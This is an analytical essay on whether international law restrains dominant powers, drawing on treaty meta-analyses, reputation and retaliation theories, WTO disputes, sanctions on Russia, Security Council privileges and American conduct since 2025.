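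In *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) reviewed 224 quantitative studies of treaties and combined the results of the 82 they judged to be of higher quality. Only treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved what their drafters intended. They found no measurable benefit overall from treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters or security.

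In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman report in a summary for policymakers that some treaties outside trade and finance may do better if they include enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty body. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference. This finding challenges the managerial school, which relies on such procedures.

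Poirier and Hoffman also found that studies measured larger effects at signature than at ratification or entry into force. They suggest that negotiations may change how governments behave, as constructivists would expect. Governments may instead sign after they have already changed their behaviour, as Von Stein's results suggest.

The review has limits that matter for dominant powers. It covers only treaties among three or more countries, so it leaves out the arms agreements between Washington and Moscow and the many two-country treaties that Goldsmith and Posner expect to work best. To compare outcomes as different as child labour and trade, the researchers converted each result into a Z-statistic, the estimated effect divided by the uncertainty in that estimate. A large value can therefore mean a big effect or a small one measured precisely. "No measurable benefit" can mean that nobody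 has studied a treaty well enough.

As in the IMF studies, averages reveal little about the strongest states. The Security Council's five permanent members would make up about 3 per cent of the countries in a sample the size of Hathaway's, so the average result would barely change if all five ignored a treaty that worked everywhere else. Evidence about dominant powers therefore has to come mainly from particular decisions.

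### Does having to give reasons limit a government?

Even the strongest states usually defend their conduct in legal terms. Zarbiyev (2026), in *When A Superpower Shrugs at International Law*, considers this "law talk" too common to dismiss as empty rhetoric. It shows that governments expect some audience to care whether their acts are legal. But ministers can decide to send in troops first and ask their lawyers for a justification afterwards.

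If legal reasons limit what a government does, it should drop or alter some plans after its lawyers review them because it cannot defend those plans legally. Legal review should leave its plans unchanged if it uses legal reasons only for show.

The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 offers some evidence that law can limit how a dominant power uses force. State Department lawyers advised that the Soviet missiles in Cuba were not an armed attack, so the United States had no right to use force in self-defence and would need approval from the Organization of American States, a regional body. Chayes and Chayes argue that this advice contributed to President Kennedy's decision to begin with a naval quarantine instead of an air strike. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, later said that because of the organisation's vote, the United States was no longer in the position of "an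 outlaw acting in violation of international law".

Chayes and Chayes do not claim that the law decided the US choice of a quarantine over an air strike in the Cuban missile crisis. Abram Chayes was the State Department's legal adviser at the time, so he was judging the influence of his own office. Apart from any legal merit, the quarantine gave the Soviet Union time to back down before anyone bombed its troops. Many international lawyers thought the quarantine broke the UN Charter anyway. At most, the episode supports the claim that legal advice made the less violent option easier to argue for.

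The evidence from inside the government is clearer for the Reagan administration's plan for missile defences in space. The ABM Treaty, as the United States had traditionally read it, prohibited testing components of such a system. The administration preferred a reading that would have allowed full testing, but Congress insisted on the traditional one. The Defense Department then set up a legal unit to check each proposed test against detailed internal rules. The unit usually approved tests because the device had too little power, or some other design feature, to work as a real component.

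Chayes and Chayes say that the unit applied its rules conscientiously. The rules were also secret, so the department can hardly have written them to impress the Soviet Union. The reviews were therefore probably not just for show, and the administration did not carry out the full testing it wanted. But the United States was interpreting its own obligations, and it would probably have rejected Soviet tests defended in the same way. Congress, not a foreign state, had forced the administration to keep the stricter reading.

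A state can also change its methods for legal reasons while keeping the same goal. The GATT trade rules prohibited import quotas, so when American steelmakers demanded protection from Japanese competition, the Nixon administration's lawyers devised another way to provide it. Japanese producers "voluntarily" limited their sales to the United States, with reason to expect official limits if they refused.

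Zarbiyev thinks great powers have a selfish reason to keep obeying international law. Even they lack the resources to enforce every demand by force. If they can turn a demand into law, most other states will comply without being forced. This arrangement lasts only if the great powers sometimes accept rules they could get away with breaking.

President Trump openly rejected this bargain when he said he did not need international law and that only his "own morality" limited his power abroad. Zarbiyev acknowledges that earlier presidents also broke basic rules on force and intervention, but he sees the apparent belief that the law is irrelevant as new. The need to give legal reasons cannot limit a government that no longer thinks it has to give them, so any remaining limit has to come from other states' responses or from domestic institutions that still require the government to justify its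 actions.

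## Can reputation, reciprocity and retaliation work against the strongest state?

A government that feels no need to justify itself may still care how other states react. Andrew Guzman's *How International Law Works* (2008) sorts these reactions into three kinds. In reciprocity, the other side stops keeping the rule too. In retaliation, it punishes the breach even at some harm to itself. The violator may also damage its reputation for keeping promises, which makes later agreements harder to get. Guzman kept Goldsmith and Posner's assumption that states are selfish, but he thought these reactions often make compliance worthwhile.

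### Reciprocity

Reciprocity needs few participants. When one party breaches an agreement, the other notices and stops performing its own side, so the violator loses the benefit of that performance. Guzman's *The Promise of International Law*, a review of Goldsmith and Posner's book, gives the example of the boundary waters treaty between the United States and Canada. Either country might gain by diverting a river before it crosses the border, but each would lose more if the other then did the same.

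The threat is credible because the injured state usually saves money or trouble by carrying it out. How much it hurts depends on what the violator needs from the injured state. In the sceptics' repeated game, a strong state that can manage without an agreement has little reason to keep it. But strong states sometimes depend on much weaker ones. The United States, for example, depends on Canadian restraint on the Columbia River, which rises in Canada.

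Reciprocity fails for some rules, such as those on human rights, because an injured state has nothing useful to withhold. Thompson (2009), in *The rational enforcement of international law*, points out that it also fails where nobody can exclude the violator from the benefits. States that cut pollution, for example, cannot keep the cleaner air from a country that refused to cut its own.

War is a harder test of reciprocity than rivers are, since the two sides are already trying to destroy each other's forces. In *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (2007), the political scientist James Morrow rated how well each side in twentieth-century wars between states kept the rules in nine areas, including chemical weapons, prisoners and the treatment of civilians. Each side tended to behave like its enemy, especially when both had ratified the relevant treaty. Democracies that had ratified a treaty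 also complied better, while ratification alone made little difference to how other governments behaved.

Morrow found that compliance was best with the rules on chemical and biological weapons and among the worst with the rules protecting civilians. Armies use gas on orders from above, so the enemy can treat an attack as government policy and respond to it. But individual soldiers can kill a prisoner or rob a village against orders, so the enemy can't easily tell whether such acts are policy.

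These patterns don't prove that fear of a response caused the restraint. Two armies may behave alike because the same war has brutalised both. Reciprocity also requires the weaker side to be able to respond in kind. A state whose enemy has no air force need not worry that its own cities will be bombed in return, although it may still worry about how its captured pilots will be treated.

### Why states leave punishment to one another

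Retaliation can hurt a state that reciprocity cannot, because the punisher may choose a different and more painful target. But punishment usually hurts the punisher too. Suppose each of ten countries loses 3 units from a breach, and any one of them could end it by imposing sanctions, but would lose 10 units by doing so. Together they lose 30 units if nobody acts, but a country acting alone would lose 10 to avoid losing 3, so each would prefer another to impose the sanctions. Economists call this a collective action problem, and Thompson calls this version the sanctioners' dilemma.

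Thompson models the decision as a simple game. A government loses c by keeping the rule and would lose s under sanctions, so the threat of sanctions deters it from breaking the rule only if s is larger than c. A second state loses v if it ignores the breach. If it imposes sanctions, it loses m in money or trade, and a further p if other countries see it as a bully and oppose it. So it imposes sanctions when v is larger than m if other countries support it, and when v is larger than m + p if they don't.

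In Thompson's version, a powerful state does the punishing. If the powerful state is the violator instead, it can absorb more harm from sanctions, and it can strike back, which raises m. It can also use aid, trade or military protection to turn third countries against the punisher, which raises p.

Thompson was nevertheless more hopeful about retaliation than Guzman was. One large country may gain so much from a rule that it will enforce it alone. Punishing a violator can also earn a country reputations for both toughness and respect for the law, which often conflict. An international court or organisation can lower p by confirming that a breach took place. It can sometimes lower m as well, as when the United States led the reversal of Iraq's invasion of Kuwait with the Security Council's backing and other countries contributed money and supplies.

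He also warned against judging retaliation only by the sanctions that states impose. When a threat works, no sanctions follow, so the visible cases are mostly those in which the threat failed. This is a fair warning, but it makes the theory harder to test, because there are also no sanctions when a government never wanted to break the rule.

### Guzman's theory of reputation

Reputation seems to avoid the sanctioners' dilemma. Other governments only have to learn of the breach and trust the violator less, which they do for their own protection, without anyone having to organise them. The violator then has to offer more, or accept less, in its next negotiation.

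Guzman's *Reputation and International Law* (2006) gives a simple model of how reputation works. Other governments roughly estimate how much a state will give up to keep its word. Suppose they expect a state with a good reputation to give up as much as 10 units, and one with a bad reputation as much as 4. If complying with a treaty turns out to mean giving up 7, the trusted state harms its reputation by breaking the treaty, and the distrusted state improves its reputation by complying.

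In this model, a state gains no reputation from compliance that requires no sacrifice. Iceland, for example, would gain none by promising not to invade Lesotho. At the other extreme, if complying with a treaty would reduce a state's payoff by 50, everyone expects both states to break it, so nobody learns anything new from the breach. Guzman accepts that strong incentives override the law more often in national security than in trade. The same reasoning suggests that a dominant power with a record of ignoring a particular rule has little reputation left to lose by ignoring it again.

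Guzman used this theory to criticize Goldsmith and Posner's doubts about treaties among many countries. They had relied partly on reputation to explain why agreements between two states work, but they left it out when they turned to larger groups, where they observed that states rarely join together to punish a violator. They doubted the effect of reputation because, among other reasons, states also want to look tough and some treaties become obsolete. Guzman replied that these reasons show only that reputation competes with other concerns, as every concern does, including the fear of retaliation.

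Goldsmith and Posner claimed that customary law has no independent influence on what states do. Guzman argued that this could be true only if a government's other reasons for and against an act were never so closely balanced that a small loss of reputation would decide the matter. He considered this implausible, but acknowledged that he knew of no strong evidence on how much custom influences states. His argument defeats the claim that custom has no effect, but it gives no reason to expect a large effect on the strongest states. Thompson thought Guzman's conclusions about reputation were fairly pessimistic in the end.

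### Whose reputation, and for what?

Downs and Jones (2002), in *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law*, questioned whether a state has a single reputation. The same state often keeps some kinds of agreement much better than others. If every breach damaged a state's reputation everywhere, states would break fewer treaties than they do and would be about equally reliable in all of them.

George Downs and Michael Jones argued in "Reputation, Compliance, and International Law" (2002) that other governments draw narrow conclusions from a breach. A recession may lead a state to raise tariffs without making it more likely to abandon an ally. Other governments therefore have reason to worry only about agreements that face similar pressures and that the violator values no more than the one it broke. If the United States broke a fishing treaty with a small country, for example, its NATO allies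 would learn little about its commitment to them.

This division favours large states. Their partners value the relationship highly and so take care to keep promises to them, whereas a large state can break an agreement with a minor partner and still seem reliable to the countries it cares about. Downs and Jones also distinguished losing reputation from other states' attempts to punish a breach by withholding something unrelated. They noted that the United States threatened to oppose China's entry to the WTO over human rights, but most other states made no threats. Such threats become less effective as the target grows larger.

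Guzman answered that having a separate reputation in each area of law can strengthen the law in some of them. If only trade disputes affect a country's reputation in trade, each one matters more, so a government that hopes to sign many trade agreements has a strong reason to comply with the ones it has. It has less reason to comply with its environmental treaties if it does not want more of them. A dominant power would therefore be most careful to comply where it still needs willing partners.

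Brewster (2009), in *The limits of reputation on compliance*, objected that a government deciding whether to comply may have left office before the state suffers much of the loss of reputation. A president with two years remaining may not care much about negotiations ten years away. Foreign governments may also expect a newly elected government to behave differently. Brewster used the detention of suspected terrorists at Guantanamo Bay to show how repairing a state's reputation depends on what observers blame. If they blamed the Bush administration, the next president could repair the damage fairly easily. If they blamed American voters, it would take a series of moderate governments. If they blamed the presidency's wide powers in wartime, only a constitutional change or a long record of restraint would help, and a single president would have little reason to try.

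Even a deservedly bad reputation may have few consequences when other countries need the violator's participation. In climate policy, Brewster argued, excluding a state that missed its targets would do more environmental harm than the missed targets. The larger the polluter, the harder it is for others to exclude it. She also objected that Guzman had given no way to measure reputation. Without one, a scholar can explain any act of compliance by assuming a large enough reputational loss. Critics found the same fault in Posner's idea of interests.

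*Reputational Costs Beyond Treaty Exclusion* argues that violating international law can mark a state as a security threat, as well as exclude it from future treaties. This could matter even to a state that wants no more treaties, because worried neighbours can arm or form alliances. However, only the extra alarm caused by the violation's illegality counts as an effect of the law.

### Outcasting

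States can also enforce rules together through the organisations they belong to, by denying a lawbreaker the benefits of cooperation and membership. Hathaway and Shapiro (2011) call this "outcasting", and it needs no police. They find it in medieval Iceland, which had courts but no force to carry out their judgments, and in the Catholic Church, whose law allowed it to exclude disobedient members from the sacraments.

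Outcasting, or excluding a state from the benefits of membership, answers the old complaint that a system without police cannot be law. But as Opinio Juris' *Outcasting* (2011) explains, international law can take away only benefits that it created. A state that gets little from membership therefore has little to lose. A dominant power may also supply many of the benefits itself, so the other members might lose its market, money or military protection if they excluded it.

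The World Trade Organization practises a mild form of outcasting. When a government loses a case and does not change its policy within a reasonable time, the winner may withdraw some of the market access it had promised the loser. *Pricing Compliance* (Brewster 2013) describes three limits on this remedy. The winner can block only about as much trade as it is losing. The amount does not rise if the loser keeps refusing to comply, and it does not cover losses from before the compliance deadline.

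### Steel, cotton and gambling

In March 2002 President George W. Bush imposed three-year tariffs of up to 30 per cent on many kinds of imported steel. He presented them as safeguards, temporary barriers that WTO rules allow when imports suddenly injure an industry. The European Union and several other members complained, and on 10 November 2003 the WTO's Appellate Body confirmed that the tariffs broke the rules. The EU was ready to put extra duties on about 2.2 billion dollars of American exports, including citrus products from Florida, a state Bush needed to win in the next year's election. He withdrew the tariffs on 4 December, more than a year early.

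Bush said that the tariffs had served their purpose, and American manufacturers that bought steel had been pressing him to end them. But he kept the tariffs until the EU was about to retaliate, which suggests that the threat mattered. The EU could have retaliated without a court ruling, but the ruling set a date and amount for lawful retaliation and made it harder for Washington to call the EU's duties an attack. Of the trade cases here, this is the clearest example of a rule stopping the United States from doing something it wanted to do.

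Brazil had less success against American cotton subsidies. It won its case, but the United States kept the subsidies, and WTO arbitrators allowed Brazil to block 294.7 million dollars of trade for 2009. In 2010 Brazil published a list of American goods for higher tariffs and prepared to suspend some patent and copyright protection. Brewster reports that the United States then agreed to pay 147 million dollars a year if Brazil held off on these measures. In 2014 the United States made a final payment of 300 million dollars and Brazil dropped the case. Seventeen other WTO members had joined the case as third parties, including the African cotton producers Benin and Chad, but none had brought its own case when Brewster wrote in 2013.

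Antigua and Barbuda, a Caribbean country of fewer than 100,000 people, challenged American restrictions on online gambling. The Appellate Body ruled partly in its favour in 2005, but the United States did not open its market. Antigua asked to retaliate by $3.4 billion a year, and in 2007 arbitrators allowed $21 million. Tariffs on American goods would mainly have made imports more expensive for Antiguans, so the arbitrators let Antigua suspend American intellectual property rights instead. The WTO formally authorised this in 2013. Antigua could in theory have sold American films and software without paying their owners, but years later it had not done so. Meanwhile, the United States moved to withdraw its gambling commitment from its list of WTO obligations and negotiated compensation with the EU and others.

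All three complainants had a ruling and a right to retaliate. The EU could hurt American exporters and the president's election prospects, so it got the policy changed. Brazil could threaten drug and software companies, which gave Washington a reason to pay Brazil but not to confront American cotton growers. Antigua had no threat it dared to carry out. The law gave weaker states a lawful way to use their existing leverage, so it did little for a state with almost none.

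Brewster thought that remedies like these might even make it easier to break a rule. She distinguished a sanction, which condemns an act and aims to deter it, from a price, which permits the act in exchange for payment. In an experiment she cites, day-care centres began to fine parents who collected their children late. More parents then came late, apparently because they felt they were paying for the extra time, and they kept coming late after the fines stopped.

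The settlement over American copyright law fits this pattern. A WTO panel found that the United States had acted unlawfully by letting some businesses play music without paying royalties. The United States paid the Europeans $3.3 million to cover three years and did not change the law. No other injured country sued. Other rich states also offer compensation instead of complying. The EU kept its ban on hormone-treated beef by offering the United States and Canada better access for other beef. But other governments' failure to sue is weak evidence that they thought no worse of the violator, since some may have found litigation too expensive.

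### The Appellate Body

A losing government could escape even these modest remedies if the WTO could not issue a final ruling. The Appellate Body needs three members to hear an appeal, and WTO governments appoint them by consensus. The United States, which accused the body of inventing obligations, began blocking all new appointments in 2017. By December 2019 too few members remained to hear new appeals, and the last member's term ended in November 2020. The seats have stayed empty because the United States has rejected repeated proposals, backed by about 130 governments, to begin filling them.

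WTO panels still hear cases, but a government that loses can appeal to the empty Appellate Body, which leaves the ruling without binding effect while the appeal is pending. Lawyers call this appealing into the void. In 2018 President Trump imposed tariffs of 25 per cent on steel and 10 per cent on aluminium, citing national security. Panels ruled against the United States in December 2022, and the Biden administration appealed into the void the following month. The United States could therefore lose the case without facing authorised retaliation, whereas a 2003 ruling on steel had opened the way to lawful European retaliation within weeks.

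In 2018 the EU, China, Canada and others put their own duties on American goods without waiting for WTO permission. They argued that the US tariffs were really safeguards and that they could therefore respond at once. Trump kept the steel tariffs in place for most of these countries. In 2020 a group that included the EU, China, Canada and Brazil set up a substitute system of appeals, which Japan and the United Kingdom later joined. It binds only governments that accept it, and the United States has not. Its members have preserved some of the old system among themselves, so the damage is smaller than the empty Appellate Body suggests. The gap is largest for disputes with the United States, which created it, although other governments, such as Indonesia, have used it too.

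### Sanctions on Russia

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the United States, the EU, the United Kingdom, Japan and others imposed a much harsher exclusion. They cut major Russian banks off from Western finance and the main network for payment messages, restricted exports of advanced technology, and stopped buying most Russian oil. They also froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves, nearly half the total. About two-thirds of the frozen money was in the EU, most of it at Euroclear, a financial depository in Belgium.

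The coalition solved the sanctioners' dilemma among its own members better than the theory predicts. European countries accepted a painful break with their main gas supplier, which had cut deliveries itself. But China, India, Brazil, South Africa, Turkey and the Gulf states did not join. Russia's share of India's crude oil imports rose from about 2 per cent before the war to more than a third as Russia offered discounts. China became Russia's most important source of machinery and electronics. Each country that stayed out weakened the sanctions and profited from the trade that others gave up.

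In April 2022 the International Monetary Fund expected the Russian economy to shrink by 8.5 per cent that year. It shrank by 1 to 2 per cent, then grew by about 4 per cent in each of the next two years, helped by heavy military spending. Growth slowed sharply in 2025, after the central bank had raised interest rates as high as 21 per cent to control inflation. Rachel Lyngaas, the US Treasury's chief sanctions economist, estimated in December 2023 that the economy was more than 5 per cent smaller than forecasters had expected before the invasion. Her department designed many of the sanctions, and the estimate also includes other effects of the war.

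Because of sanctions, Russia lost income, paid more for smuggled components and could no longer use much of its savings. The sanctions did not reverse the breach, and Russia was still fighting at the end of 2025. They may have limited how many weapons Russia could build or discouraged other governments from similar invasions, but neither effect is easy to show.

International law restrained the coalition as well as Russia, because it influenced how the coalition used the frozen money. Lawful countermeasures have to be reversible as far as possible, so freezing reserves is easier to defend than taking them. The G7 governments lent Ukraine $50 billion and planned to recover it from the earnings on the assets. In December 2025, EU leaders failed to agree on a larger loan based on the assets themselves, partly because Belgium feared lawsuits and Russian retaliation. They chose to borrow €90 billion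 instead.

No comparable coalition punished the United States after it invaded Iraq in 2003, though many governments considered the invasion illegal. Part of the reason is that Russia claimed to annex territory and threatened nearby countries. But Russia was also easier to punish, because it had kept its savings in dollars, euros and other currencies that its opponents issued, and its economy was a small fraction of theirs. Other governments could not punish the United States in the same way because it issues the dollar, and many of them also relied on it for their defence.

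## Do dominant powers write exceptions for themselves into the law?

A state that others cannot easily punish may still prefer not to break the law openly. If it has enough influence over how international law is written, it can obtain rules that bind it less than everyone else. In a 1903 treaty, for example, Cuba agreed that the United States could intervene to preserve Cuban independence and to maintain a government "adequate for the protection of life, property, and individual liberty". Washington had made these terms a condition of ending its military occupation. It sent troops back in 1906, and the clause remained in force until 1934.

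### Hegemonic international law

*Hegemonic International Law* (Vagts 2001) uses the Cuban treaty to illustrate what international law might become if one state dominated the others. Vagts took no position on whether the United States was such a state. He argued that a hegemon would not do without law altogether, because its companies need rules for trade and weaker states need to know what it expects of them.

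The content of the law would have to change, though. States would have to drop or heavily qualify the principles of legal equality and non-intervention in one another's internal affairs. The hegemon would stay out of treaties that might help weaker states combine against it, while treating the parts of those treaties it liked as customary law. To escape a treaty it had already joined, it could claim that circumstances had changed.

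The Cuban treaty also illustrates Morgenthau's point about vague rules. It did not define an "adequate" government, so in practice the United States decided when Cuba lacked one. Carl Schmitt, the German jurist who defended the Nazi order in Europe, considered the clause a fine example of how a hegemon drafts law.

A hegemon can also make rules through the Security Council. Alvarez (2003), in *Hegemonic International Law Revisited*, called these rules global hegemonic international law. He wrote that such a rule "leaves no fingerprints" because the Council as a whole adopts it.

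### Using the law and withdrawing from it

Krisch's *International Law in Times of Hegemony* (2005) draws on periods of Spanish, British and American dominance and finds that hegemons use international law where it serves them and try to make it more hierarchical. They withdraw from the parts that limit them too much, and often substitute their own domestic law. Under US law, for example, the president publishes an annual list of countries that he judges to have failed to cooperate against drug trafficking. These countries can lose American aid under a rule on which foreign governments have no vote.

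Krisch also considered why a hegemon would accept shared rules. *Imperial International Law* (Krisch 2004), an earlier version of the argument, took three reasons from the political scientist Lisa Martin. A general rule saves the hegemon from negotiating with every country separately. Weaker states that had a say in the rule follow it more willingly, so enforcement takes less effort. The rule may also outlast the hegemon's decline. Krisch added a fourth reason, legitimacy, which Franck also thought encouraged compliance.

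Like Zarbiyev, Krisch thinks a dominant state gets this benefit only if the law sometimes resists it. His account doesn't establish how often this happens. He offered his historical cases as illustrations, not a test, partly because there have been so few hegemons.

The Finnish lawyer Martti Koskenniemi uses the word "hegemony" for a contest over language in which states try to present their own interests as universal principles. For a time, everyone calls the winners' principles international law. Verfassungsblog's *Structural Rivalry, Hegemonic Contestation, and the Dynamic Resilience of International Law* (2026) uses this idea to explain why even dominant states never get exactly the law they want. The outcome depends partly on their rivals' resistance.

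In *The Laws That Rule Us*, Koskenniemi also discusses the historian Perry Anderson's argument that the Charter's phrase "sovereign equality" hides a deeply hierarchical world. In some treaties, the hierarchy is explicit.

### Privileges for the permanent five

In *Great Powers and Outlaw States* (2004), the legal scholar Gerry Simpson used the term "legalised hegemony" for a system in which the rules openly give a few great powers special rights, and smaller states recognise those rights. The great powers treat one another roughly as equals. Simpson traced this system to the Congress of Vienna, where the victors over Napoleon reorganised Europe in 1815.

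The Security Council is the clearest modern example. When governments met in San Francisco in 1945 to finish the UN Charter, many smaller states objected to the veto. The great powers replied that there would be no United Nations without it. Senator Tom Connally, a member of the American delegation, tore up a copy of the draft in front of the other delegates to show them what rejecting the veto would mean.

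Each of the permanent five can also block reform of the Security Council, including changes to its own privileges, because Article 108 of the Charter requires all five to ratify any amendment. In September 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called reform of the Council an absolute priority and complained that powers sitting on it were themselves violating international law, according to The New Indian Express' *Global powers that themselves violate international law sit in Security Council* (2026).

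The veto protects the permanent members of the UN Security Council from enforcement, but it does not exempt them from the UN Charter's prohibition on the use of force. Each permanent member can also use its veto to deny the others the Council's approval, so the veto is less useful to any one of them than it would be to a single hegemon.

### Two classes of state in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, defines a nuclear-weapon state as a country that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, France and China met this test. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and must accept international inspections to check that they are not diverting nuclear material to weapons.

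In return for agreeing not to acquire nuclear weapons, non-nuclear members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty receive a right to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise in Article VI that every member will negotiate in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race and on disarmament. The treaty sets no deadline. In 1995 its members extended it indefinitely, and the non-nuclear states lost some of their leverage because they could no longer threaten to let it expire.

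Nearly every country has joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and many had their own reasons to join. A state that gives up nuclear weapons is safer if its neighbours give them up too. So although the bargain was unequal, strong states did not simply impose it on weak ones. A country determined enough to acquire the bomb could also stay outside the treaty, as India, Pakistan and Israel did.

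### Resolutions 1373 and 1540

Before 2001, the Security Council mostly gave orders about particular conflicts or countries. On 28 September 2001, less than three weeks after the attacks on New York and Washington, it adopted Resolution 1373, which applied to every state and had no end date. The resolution required governments to make financing terrorism a crime, freeze terrorists' assets, deny them refuge and report on their progress to a new committee. Talmon (2005), in *The Security Council as World Legislature*, quotes Costa Rica's representative as saying that the Council had legislated for other countries for the first time in history.

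The Council took some of these duties from a 1999 treaty on terrorist financing that had not yet come into force. Alvarez points out that the treaty protected the rights of accused people more than the Council's version did. States that might have refused to sign the treaty now had to carry out much of it. The United States was well placed to comply, and it offered its report to the committee, which included an account of its new Patriot Act, as a model for other countries.

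Other governments benefited too. The Council had not defined terrorism, and the committee's British chairman indicated that each state could define it within its own jurisdiction. Some governments used this freedom to repress their opponents, so American interests alone cannot explain the resolution.

The Council did something similar in April 2004 with Resolution 1540, which requires all states to pass laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other private groups. The permanent five negotiated a draft among themselves before consulting more widely. After other countries raised concerns, the final text specified that it did not change anyone's rights or duties under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It also did not restrict the permanent members' arsenals. *A Global Constitution* (Doyle 2010) discusses both resolutions as part of a trend towards "global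 legislation".

Neither resolution contains an exception for the United States, which has the same duties as Fiji. The two countries are unequal when the Council makes such rules, because any permanent member can veto one it would find inconvenient, whereas Fiji has to obey whatever the Council adopts.

This power has limits. *'War on Terror' and Hegemony* (Kınacıoğlu, 2012) describes how the United States also tried to develop a new norm permitting pre-emptive force. Washington never persuaded the Council to adopt one. The Council's separate blacklist of people linked to al-Qaeda and the Taliban was also challenged in court. Alvarez cites a 2002 report that Washington had nominated the vast majority of the roughly 200 people then listed. In 2008 the European Court of Justice annulled the EU's freeze on the assets of one of them, the Saudi businessman Yassin Kadi, because he had no proper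 chance to answer the case against him. The following year, the Council created an ombudsperson to examine requests for removal.

### Ikenberry's argument that leading states bind themselves

The American political scientist John Ikenberry drew a more hopeful conclusion from the same institutions. In *After Victory* (2001), he examined what the leading state does after winning a major war. The winner is unusually powerful but knows its advantage may not last. Weaker states worry that it will dominate or abandon them. If it tries to rule by force, it has to watch them constantly, and they have reason to unite against it.

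Ikenberry thought the leading state could do better by offering a bargain. It would join institutions that limit how it uses its power and give weaker states a say. In return, the weaker states would accept an order that favours the leading state and is hard to overturn later. He expected democracies to make this offer more convincingly, because foreigners can see how a democracy reaches decisions and can lobby it.

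Ikenberry and the scholars of hegemonic law agree that the leading state benefits from the rules, but they disagree about how much it gives up. If Ikenberry is right, the leading state should sometimes accept a result it dislikes even when it could get its way.

### The institutions of the 1940s

The United States accepted some limits after the Second World War but kept several ways to avoid them. The North Atlantic Treaty of 1949 commits its members to help an ally under attack, but each member decides what action is necessary. At the International Monetary Fund, voting power depends mainly on a country's financial contribution. The most important decisions now need 85 per cent of the votes, and the United States has about 16.5 per cent, so it can block them alone.

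The GATT trade rules fit Ikenberry's argument better. Each member had one vote, and the United States accepted limits on its own tariffs. But American farm law soon required import quotas that the GATT prohibited. In 1955 the other members gave the United States a waiver with no end date, which lasted until the World Trade Organization succeeded the GATT in 1995.

The monetary system is a harder test, because one American promise became a burden. The United States had agreed to sell gold to foreign central banks at 35 dollars an ounce. By 1971 foreigners held far more dollars than the American gold stock could cover, and President Nixon suspended the sales without consulting the other members, who could not make him resume them. The United States had kept the promise for about a quarter of a century, longer than a pure sceptic might expect, but broke it when keeping it threatened American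 economic policy.

Hakimi and Cogan (2025), in *The End of the U.S.-Backed International Order*, describe the relationship between international law and a powerful state as conditional on both sides. The law makes the state's policies seem legitimate, and the state makes the law effective. This account explains why the arrangement lasted for decades, and it does not assume that either side's support was permanent.

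### American conduct since 2025

The United States has since abandoned much of this restraint. In 2025 it began leaving the World Health Organization and the Paris climate agreement, as The Guardian recounts, and imposed sanctions on the International Criminal Court. It also raised tariffs well above the ceilings it had accepted at the World Trade Organization and threatened to take Greenland from Denmark, a NATO ally.

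This does not refute Ikenberry's argument, because a government may misjudge its own interests. But his theory also predicts that the American order will become harder to run as other countries stop cooperating willingly and look for alternatives.

At first, American pressure brought concessions. In June 2025 most NATO members agreed to raise their defence and related spending to 5 per cent of national income by 2035. A month later the European Union accepted an American tariff of 15 per cent on most of its exports and promised to remove its own tariffs on American industrial goods. The United States could not have obtained such one-sided terms under the ordinary trade rules.

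There are also signs of the reaction Ikenberry would expect. In January 2026 the EU signed a trade agreement with the South American bloc Mercosur and finished negotiating another with India. Both negotiations began many years earlier, so American conduct was at most one of the reasons they succeeded. The savings Ikenberry describes build up over decades, so less than two years of evidence cannot show whether the United States has lost them.

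### American, Russian and Chinese exceptions

The United States has long promoted treaties for others while exempting itself from parts of them. The Canadian scholar Michael Ignatieff called this exemptionalism. When the United States joined the main treaty on civil and political rights in 1992, for example, it reserved the right to execute people for crimes they committed as children. The US Supreme Court ended such executions in 2005. American governments have also tried to prevent the International Criminal Court from prosecuting their citizens.

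In the Western Hemisphere, the United States has claimed more than an exemption. The Monroe Doctrine of 1823 warned European powers against new colonies in the Americas, and in 1904 President Theodore Roosevelt added a right for the United States to police its neighbours. The doctrine was even written into the founding treaty of the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, although the United States never joined the League. Article 21 of that treaty, the Covenant, provided that the Covenant did not affect "regional understandings like the Monroe doctrine".

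The UN Charter contains no such clause. In 1948 the United States also signed the Charter of the Organization of American States, which prohibits intervention in another state's affairs for any reason whatever. In its National Security Strategy of late 2025, the United States nevertheless announced a "Trump Corollary" to the Monroe Doctrine, under which it would stop outside competitors from stationing forces or controlling vital assets in the hemisphere. The operation in Venezuela followed within weeks. Unlike the treaty with Cuba, the new policy is not based on any legal text.

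Russia claims similar rights over its neighbours. After the war with Georgia in 2008, President Dmitry Medvedev spoke of regions where Russia had "privileged interests". In December 2021 Russia tried to put this claim into law by proposing a treaty under which NATO would admit neither Ukraine nor any other new member, and its older members would withdraw the forces they had sent to eastern Europe since May 1997. NATO refused, and Russia invaded Ukraine about two months after making the proposal.

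China relies more on the language of sovereignty. It rejects criticism of its treatment of the Uyghurs in Xinjiang as interference in its internal affairs. But the national security law it imposed on Hong Kong in 2020 covers acts that foreigners commit abroad, and China abstained on a Security Council resolution condemning Russia's invasion of Ukraine. In 2016, two years after Russia annexed Crimea, China and Russia issued a joint declaration supporting sovereign equality and non-intervention.

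In *Authoritarian International Law?* (2020), the law professor Tom Ginsburg argues that authoritarian governments use international law to help themselves stay in power. They favour rules that keep foreign critics out, usually avoid strong independent courts, and cooperate against their opponents. For example, members of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, which includes China, Russia and several Central Asian states, have agreed to act together against terrorism, separatism and extremism, terms broad enough to cover peaceful dissidents.

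Such rules benefit the rulers of small authoritarian states as well as large ones, so they are not in themselves a great-power privilege. But they give China and Russia something appealing to offer. Verfassungsblog notes that America's main rivals used the organisation's 2025 summit to present themselves as defenders of international law, emphasising sovereignty and consent. Meanwhile, the United States was giving up some of its influence over what that law would mean.

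### Does an exception show that the law matters?

A government that expected to ignore a rule would have little reason to bargain for an exemption from it. In 1955 the United States could have imposed its farm quotas without asking anyone. Its request for a waiver suggests that it saw some value in acting lawfully, if only to avoid lawful retaliation. But once it had the waiver, the GATT no longer limited its farm quotas.

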